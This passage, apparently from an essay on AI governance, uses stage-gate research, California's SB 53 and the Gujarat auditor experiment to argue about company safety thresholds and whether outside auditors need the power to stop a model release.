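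However, dividing a project into stages is not enough to keep the choice open. Many companies use a *stage-gate process*, in which managers review a project at fixed points, or gates, and decide whether to fund the next stage. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied this process at the phone maker Sony Ericsson. At the early gates, there was too much uncertainty for anyone to show that a project's business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing the project and often did not update the case. When they did lower their estimates, the extra attention this brought seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same patterns at a second company.

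Surprisingly, a worse forecast could protect a project. Senior managers who notice a problem may want to solve it, and sometimes they succeed. Companies may also bother to revise forecasts mainly for projects they want to save. In either case, the project could deserve to survive, so the pattern alone does not prove bias.

Despite these two studies, a company may still need outside decision makers. Keeping the original people worked when they knew from the start which event mattered and then received clear news about it. At Sony Ericsson, the early evidence was unclear, and the later evidence often never reached the business case. Safety testing can easily have the same problems, since it is hard to predict what an early version of a model will do after more training. A company that relies on its original team should at least have someone else run the tests and update the safety case at every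 gate, whether or not the team asks.

### Company thresholds and outside auditors

A safety threshold written by the company that has to obey it resembles the rules the executives wrote for themselves. A company can also rewrite such a threshold when it is close to reaching it, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. But companies publish their thresholds, so ignoring one has worse consequences for them than ignoring a rule had for the executives, and several people usually have to agree to do it.

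Governments can make it more expensive for a company to ignore its own rules. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, so the law does little about rules that are too lenient.

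A regulator could set the threshold instead, which would be closer to the rule that worked in the 1997 experiment. But in that experiment the right decision followed from the financial figures, whereas nobody can calculate how much deception in a test makes a model too dangerous to release. A threshold set in law may also be out of date within a year.

Outside review resembles a new decision maker only if the reviewer can stop a release. In the earlier example of a prepared launch, preparing is worth 12 − 28*m*, where *m* is the chance that the company overrides a bad test result. A company that overrides half of them loses 2 on average. Suppose an outside reviewer would object to 80% of these overrides:

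| Reviewer's power | Bad results overridden | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50% | −2 |
| Can advise, and the company listens a quarter of the time | 40% | 0.8 |
| Can stop the release | 10% | 9.2 |

A reviewer with this power will sometimes block a good model. The tests come back good six times in ten, and a release is then worth 70, so blocking a fraction *q* of these models lowers the company's expected value by 42*q*. This company gains from the reviewer as long as *q* is below about 27%. A more careful company, which overrides only a fifth of its bad results, gains only if *q* is below about 11%. The careful company therefore has a reasonable case against a reviewer who blocks too many good models, though a reckless company trying to avoid a good reviewer may make exactly the same argument. If the public bore much of the harm from unsafe models, it would accept more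 blocked models than either company would.

The auditors due under the White House commitments of 2026 do not yet appear to have such power. The accord is voluntary, and its deadlines for hiring auditors and for setting minimum standards in January 2027 do not settle what happens if an auditor objects to a release. Unless the standards or the companies' contracts give auditors a veto, they will be able to examine, report and perhaps resign, but the company will still decide whether to release.

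The standards will cover the companies' internal controls, which suggests that auditors may focus more on whether a company follows its procedures than on whether a particular model is safe. That would still be useful, because an executive who planned to ignore a stopping rule would know that the auditors would record it. But a company with a lenient rule could pass the audit by following it.

Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck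 some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the plants then polluted less. The auditors could not close a plant, so honest reports can change behavior even when the auditor has no veto, at least when a regulator reads the reports and can impose penalties.

The six AI companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat normally did. The January standards could correct for this by having someone else assign the auditors and by protecting them from dismissal after a critical report. They could also require a company to wait for the report before releasing a model. Otherwise the report could arrive when customers are already using the model, making it the kind of late document that Breyer expected to change nothing.
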